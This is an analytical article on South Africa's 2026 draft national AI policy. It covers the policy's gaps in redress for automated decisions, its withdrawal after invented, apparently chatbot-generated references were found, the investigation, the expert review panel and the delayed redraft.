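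The safety section deals instead with cyberattacks on AI systems, deepfakes, misinformation, and products that manipulate children. These are real harms, and a middle-income country that builds no frontier models can do something about them. But the department expected South Africans to use foreign models widely, including in government, and those models carry "unpredictable risks". One passage on possible legislation suggests regulating applications before models and infrastructure. That order makes sense if the main danger is a biased hiring tool, but less so if the danger is in the model itself, because a hospital or a bank can't easily find or fix it.

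### A wrongly refused loan

The draft gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. The scheme should therefore handle cases like this one well: a bank's algorithm rejects a woman's home loan application because it has wrongly linked her to another person's default.

The bank would first have to tell her, in plain language, that an automated system had affected her. The department set no deadline for this notice and did not say what it must contain. If the letter said only that "automated tools" had helped with her application, she would have no reason to suspect a mix-up.

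She would then want an explanation, and existing law gives her some protection. Section 71 of the *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA), published in the Government Gazette, restricts decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated profiling, including profiling of creditworthiness. A bank can make such a decision about a contract if it protects the customer's interests. It must let her respond and give her enough information about the "underlying logic" to do so. *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* points out that the law grants no explicit right to an explanation. The draft would add a duty to be "sufficiently explainable", but it leaves open whether she gets the reason for her own refusal (the old debt) or a general description of how the bank scores people, which would not help her.

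If the bank follows the human-in-the-loop rule by having an employee approve each refusal, it could argue that section 71 does not apply because the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The department relied on both rules without saying how they fit together.

If the bank won't reconsider, she could take the refusal to the AI Ombudsperson. The draft promises "redress" but does not say whether the Ombudsperson could order the bank to reconsider, how long that would take, or whether she must complain to the bank first. She might also go to the Information Regulator, since the error involves her personal data, or to a financial regulator. The draft does not say where she should start or what happens if two of these bodies disagree.

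An audit might show that the algorithm had made the same mistake with hundreds of other people. The Regulatory Authority could carry one out, but the draft doesn't say whether her complaint would trigger it or whether the Authority could make the bank stop using the system. Financial regulators also have a claim to that role. The department promised to publish audits, which could help other customers learn that they had been wronged.

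Compensation is the least certain step. The Superfund is for cases where liability is "difficult to determine", and liability looks easy to determine here because the bank chose the system and the draft requires it to name an accountable official. She would probably have to claim from the bank, in court if necessary. If the bank blamed a software supplier and the supplier blamed a credit bureau, the Superfund might apply, but the draft doesn't specify who decides that liability is unclear enough. It also doesn't specify whether she could recover the cost of losing the house or only her application fee.

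### A timetable that began in the past

The department planned to implement the policy over three financial years, which in South Africa run from April to March. In 2025/26 it would finalise the policy, publish draft rules on unacceptable risks and start work on guidelines. In 2026/27 it would publish the guidelines, bring in rules for high-risk uses, draft rules for other uses, adopt strategies for each sector, and begin designing and funding the new bodies. The remaining steps would follow in 2027/28.

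The draft appeared on 10 April 2026, ten days after the first of those years had ended. Baker McKenzie reported that in February officials had given Parliament a more realistic schedule, with a final policy in 2026/27 and sector strategies from 2027/28. The gazetted draft seems to have kept the earlier schedule.

The order of the steps is a more serious problem than the dates. High-risk rules would take effect in the same year that officials began to design the bodies meant to check them. Existing regulators could fill the gap for a while, but if they can, the case for a new Authority is weaker.

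### Objections to the substance

Most critics objected to the proposed institutions. TechCentral noted that the department gave no budget for any of them, although the government already struggles to fund its existing bodies. Free SA, a campaign group, told Parliament that the new structures could duplicate existing work and create barriers for small firms, according to ChannelWise's *Free SA highlights the dangers of overregulating AI*. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026), wanted the next version to use existing law where possible and do more to encourage AI development.

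Fourie made the most detailed case. He would halve the number of bodies and publish rules for each one before it is created, setting out who appoints and removes its members, how large its budget can be, and when it closes. Without such rules, he argued, large companies can shape a regulator to suit themselves, because they have the staff to master complicated requirements and small rivals don't. He also objected to modelling the Superfund on the Road Accident Fund, which pays people hurt in road crashes and has a large deficit and a backlog of claims. A fuel levy finances the Road Accident Fund, so drivers pay roughly in line with how much they drive. The department suggested no equivalent charge for AI.

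His argument that policy should put adoption first has weaker evidence behind it. In the survey he cites, 95% of managers used AI at work, but the 358 respondents were self-selected readers of an economics bureau's website, and Fourie himself warns that they don't represent the country. Wider adoption also wouldn't help the woman refused a loan, because she never chose to use the bank's algorithm. As more banks adopt such systems, she has a greater need for somewhere to complain.

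Kaveer Beharee, founder of Ubiquity AI, was worried about weak enforcement. In *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa's AI governance landscape?*, Schutters (2026) quotes him calling a framework without capable, well-resourced enforcement "theatre". This is compatible with Fourie's complaint, since one regulator with engineers and a budget would protect people better than seven bodies without either.

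The technology investor Stafford Masie warned that the draft risked "regulating away" the country's part in the global AI economy by putting governance ahead of infrastructure, TechCentral reported. This is a little unfair, because the draft has several pages on supercomputers, fibre, satellites and electricity. But those pages have no budget either, so an investor would learn little from them about what the state would build.

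The journalist de Wet (2026), in *Hallucinations aren't the big insult in SA's draft AI policy*, argued that the document "does not contain any policy", meaning that the department had listed every approach and chosen none. Much in the draft supports this. It sets out four strategies (ethics first, flexible regulation, economic growth, and alignment with global standards) and concludes that a combination of all four would be ideal. It later "advocates for" three more approaches, each marked as an option. But de Wet goes too far in saying that the government made no decision of consequence, since it decided to propose a regulator, an ombud and a compensation fund, even if nobody had costed them.

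The department had already answered some of this in its explanatory note. It called the draft a "work-in-progress" and said it had kept the wording vague so that industry and experts could help find the right definitions. It also suggested that the Commission's office could house some of the other bodies. Consultation is a good way to settle what "high-risk" should mean, but the government has to decide for itself how much to spend and which of its regulators should be in charge. Sharing an office would save money, though an ombudsperson who worked for the Commission might find it awkward to rule against a government system that the Commission had promoted.

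## How the draft was withdrawn and is being rewritten

Malatsi withdrew the draft policy after 16 days because journalists had checked its reference list and found that some of the works did not exist.

### What News24 found

The department began work on the policy in 2024 and took it through many versions. In February 2026, Baker McKenzie noted that the draft had entered the Cabinet process. SAnews reported that Cabinet approved it for comment on 25 March and at a special sitting on 1 April. The draft appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April.

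On 24 April an organisation called Article One wrote to Malatsi about problems with the draft, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The next day, News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of the 67 references were made up, which led to the draft's withdrawal. One was an article on regulating AI in an "AI Policy Journal" that does not seem to exist. Another cited a real journal, the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, whose managing editor said it had never published the article or anyone with the lead author's surname. The economist Johan Fourie checked three entries for News24 and couldn't find them.

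Chatbots often invent references. A language model produces text that is likely to follow what came before, so it can give a plausible author, title and page range for a source that doesn't exist. The reference looks fine in a list, but anyone who searches for it won't find it.

The six false entries are 9% of the 67 on the list, but that figure probably understates the problem. The list names 28 organisations that had commented on the 2024 framework. If those submissions are among the 67 entries, at least 15% of the rest were false. The true total is uncertain because News24 could not settle every case. Schutters gave another example in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations*, a 2024 paper credited to the *European Journal of Law and Technology* and cited to support the draft's categories of high-risk AI. Schutters also reported that the false sources affected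 three of the draft's six pillars.

In its first reply to News24, the department called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the draft's substance or integrity. But on 26 April, Malatsi said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility.

The public could still officially comment on the draft until 10 June, more than six weeks after Malatsi's announcement. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and the notice of 12 June formally withdrew the draft "in its entirety" from that day, ITWeb reported.

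### The checks nobody made

The Next Web pointed out that civil servants, outside experts, the minister's office and Cabinet all had a chance to look at the draft before publication. Malatsi told the portfolio committee on 26 May that internal checks had raised no concern until News24 published its report. According to ITWeb, he said his own office "did not individually go through the verification of each reference".

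Nkosinathi Ndlovu noted in TechCentral that officials who send a document to Cabinet or the Gazette do not have to disclose AI use or confirm that the citations are real. He thought a junior official could do much of the checking in an afternoon. He also cited an Australian case in which the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a government report with invented references. That report had passed Deloitte's own quality review. Reviewers who read for argument and style can easily miss a false source, especially in a well-written document.

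The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told MPs that the officials under investigation had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft, which they had not disclosed at the time. She also said the references came from a document from Chile, translated from Spanish, that officials had used as background material. When the committee's chairperson, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, asked whether this meant that Chile's false references had ended up in South Africa's policy, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it, Moonstone reported.

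The Chilean explanation is hard to believe as it stands. Of the five false articles News24 listed, four have "South Africa" in the title and the fifth has "Africa". A Chilean document would have little reason to cite an article on AI and social justice in South Africa. A chatbot more likely wrote or adapted the entries while someone was using it on the South African text. That would mean the tool did more than the editing the officials admitted to.

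### Malatsi's explanation, April to September

On 26 April, Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations had gone into the draft without proper verification, and that the lapse "proves why vigilant human oversight" of AI is critical. In a television interview soon afterwards, he took responsibility, as the minister in charge, for the lack of "robust oversight", according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *ANC wants Malatsi dragged to Parly over botched draft AI policy*.

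By May, Malatsi was emphasising more the role of the people who had used AI without saying so. In his budget speech he said that someone had used generative AI "irresponsibly" during drafting. Two weeks later he told the committee that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He saw nothing wrong with using AI, but objected that nobody had disclosed it or warned that some references were unverified, and that the department had no system to catch either omission.

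He spoke about it again in September at the government technology conference in Durban. "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", he said (Whitehead, 2026, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*). But he also said his side had been "very, very robust in the feedback" to the department from the first draft (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*).

Both statements can be true, since someone can argue over a draft's proposals for months without checking any of its sources. But the second helps Malatsi less than he may have intended. If his office had pressed the department hard from the start, it also read and let through a draft with a timetable whose first year had already ended and a regulator whose name changed partway through.

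His lesson about human oversight also needs to be more specific. Many people oversaw this draft, but none of them was assigned to look up the references, so each could assume that someone else had done it.

### Who answered for it

On 28 April Malatsi wrote to Sangoni-Diko, an ANC MP. He said he had told the director-general to investigate, and asked to appear before the committee once she had finished (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*). The same day, the ANC's study group on communications demanded that he appear immediately. The ministry says it sent the letter before that demand.

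The department suspended two officials as a precaution and did not name them. Jordan-Dyani told MPs in May that suspension was not a finding of guilt, that hearings would start within weeks, and that the department meant to finish within 60 days, which would have been late July. She promised to update the committee afterwards. The department does not appear to have published an outcome.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1467* includes a BusinessTech report that the communications and home affairs departments had suspended four officials between them. Home Affairs had published a revised white paper that also reportedly contained false references. Both cases arose in the same month, which suggests that the weakness was not confined to Malatsi's staff.

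The ANC study group was "deeply troubled" that officials had drafted such an important document without checking whether its evidence was real. It accused the department of passing off AI output as policy analysis and asked for a new process "driven by human expertise". Sangoni-Diko wanted the redraft done "without using ChatGPT this time" and accused Malatsi of looking for a "scape-bot", TechCentral reported. Dean Macpherson, the public works minister and a fellow DA member, defended Malatsi.

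The ANC was right about the missing checks, but it shares the blame. Its ministers sit in the Cabinet that approved the draft, and Malatsi's deputy, Mondli Gungubele, is an ANC member.

At the hearing on 26 May, MPs complained that the department's short presentation dealt with remedies and hardly explained what had happened. The complaint was fair, but Jordan-Dyani also declined several questions because the investigation was still under way. MPs from different parties asked whether the two officials were scapegoats for a wider failure. Malatsi accepted that the failure went beyond individuals, and Jordan-Dyani denied wanting scapegoats. As far as the public record shows, though, the two officials are the only people in the department who have faced formal consequences.

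### Do the proposals survive?

Malatsi has defended the draft's content more firmly than its references. In *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*, Mzekandaba (2026) quotes him telling MPs that until the exposé "a reasonable size of the substance of the policy had not been widely contested". This is weak evidence that the content was sound, because most organisations would still have been writing their comments two weeks into a two-month consultation, and critics had already attacked the number of new bodies and the emphasis on governance.

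A better argument for keeping some of the proposals is that they don't depend on the made-up sources. Whether South Africa needs an AI ombudsperson depends on how well people can already challenge automated decisions. The government could support risk-based rules by citing the European Union's AI Act instead of a non-existent European paper. A week after the withdrawal, the law firm DLA Piper assessed the proposals on their merits. It called the set of new oversight bodies "sensible, in principle", but listed many details that the government still had to work out.

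False references do more damage where the draft makes factual claims, for example about how AI affects jobs or inequality in South Africa. A reader can't tell whether an official knew the claim was true but lacked a citation, or whether a chatbot supplied both the claim and the citation. Fourie told News24 that doubts would now extend "to the credibility of the entire document". Someone therefore has to check each factual claim in the draft, not just fix the bibliography.

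### The review panel

Malatsi announced a seven-member expert panel in his budget speech on 12 May.

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, where he heads its machine intelligence institute |
| Vukosi Marivate | Director of an institute for data science and AI at the University of Pretoria |
| Alison Gillwald | Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town |
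| Heather Irvine | Co-head of the technology practice at the law firm Bowmans |
| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner at the National Planning Commission |
| Jabu Mtsweni | Head of cyber and information security at the state research council, the CSIR |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate at Tshikosi Attorneys |

The department is writing the new text with advice from the panel. Panel members judge whether the withdrawn draft's positions are sound and its evidence adequate, say which sections to change or remove, and answer specific questions from the minister. At the end, they give an opinion on whether the new text reflects their advice. They have no veto, and their listed tasks do not include publishing that opinion. If the department ignored their advice, the public might not find out unless a panellist spoke up.

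One of the panel's tasks is to recommend real, published sources "to replace fictitious citations". Looking for a source to support a sentence that is already written can easily leave a false claim in place. The members can avoid this by using their broader power to assess the evidence, if they check each claim before looking for a source and drop those that fail.

Some MPs would have preferred a larger meeting of interested groups, and asked how Malatsi had chosen the members. He replied that he had wanted a manageable team with a mix of skills, and that the department would still consult others. The members had to declare conflicts of interest, which matters for people such as Irvine, whose firm advises technology clients. They are unpaid and have full-time jobs, which may have made it harder to keep to the schedule.

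When an MP asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, Malatsi answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't". He hopes officials will learn from working with the panel. Leaving the writing to a department that he says lacks the expertise looks odd, but the department will have to carry out the policy and could end up no more capable than before if outsiders wrote the whole text.

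### New rules on using AI

The department has also adopted internal rules on the responsible use of AI, though accounts differ on how far along they were by late May. The Citizen reported that the department had already imposed them, and Jordan-Dyani said they had been through its governance structures, but Moonstone described a framework still in development. Officials would have to disclose AI use, validate the output and name someone accountable for it. Jordan-Dyani also wants checks that work when people don't disclose their AI use, and is working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance for other departments.

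It is right to aim for checks that don't depend on honesty, since the two officials had not volunteered that they used ChatGPT. The department would do best to start with the references, because anyone can check whether a cited article exists, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the citation. Software that claims to detect AI-written text often makes mistakes.

After the withdrawal, the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) made broader recommendations. It wants officials to disclose AI use in policymaking, label and verify AI-generated content, and document their methods and sources. It also wants independent experts to review policy that relies on AI, and it wants to make clear who is accountable for the resulting decisions. The academy saw the withdrawal as a chance to write a better policy.

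Malatsi's plan covers much of this, but only for one department and one document, and it doesn't bind Home Affairs or any other ministry. Ndlovu's proposal would require a written sign-off on citations before any department sent a document to Cabinet or the Gazette. Consultants who write for the government would also have to declare their AI tools. Cabinet could adopt such a rule without waiting for an AI policy.

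### The slipping timetable

In April, Malatsi gave no date for a new draft, as Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) noted. On 26 May, his officials gave MPs a month-by-month plan. The panel would do its review in July and August, the department would draft in August and September, and the text would reach Cabinet by November. Public comment would open in January 2027, and Malatsi aimed to finish the policy by the end of the financial year in March.

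That last target was never realistic, because a two-month comment period starting in January would end in March at the earliest. That would leave a few weeks at most to read the submissions, revise the text and take it back to Cabinet.

In May, Malatsi had offered March 2027 as the date for a final policy. By September, he was promising instead to have the new draft, which the public had not yet seen, before Cabinet by the end of the financial year, also in March 2027. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, reported at the end of October that the text would stay unpublished until Cabinet cleared it for comment.

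Van Rooyen reported that the drafters were by then working to a deadline of 30 November, two months later than the May plan. The department does not appear to have announced whether they met it. Even if they did, the schedule allows about four months between a finished draft and Cabinet, some of which could go on the panel's final opinion and on consulting other departments. After what happened in April, it is reasonable to take a few months to check the sources properly, but the department has given the public little to show whether it is using the time for that.

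### Parliament in November

When MPs tried to find out in late November, the officials rewriting the policy told the portfolio committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). Officials could tell MPs whether the drafting was on schedule, how often the panel had met or how the disciplinary cases had ended without disclosing the text, which may well have to stay confidential until Cabinet has seen it. In May the department had presented a detailed plan to the same committee.

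At that meeting the committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. A committee of the National Assembly can introduce a bill itself, so MPs would not need to wait for Malatsi. But they would have to settle points that the withdrawn draft left open, such as the penalties a regulator could impose, and the officials who know most about those points had just told the committee they could not discuss them.
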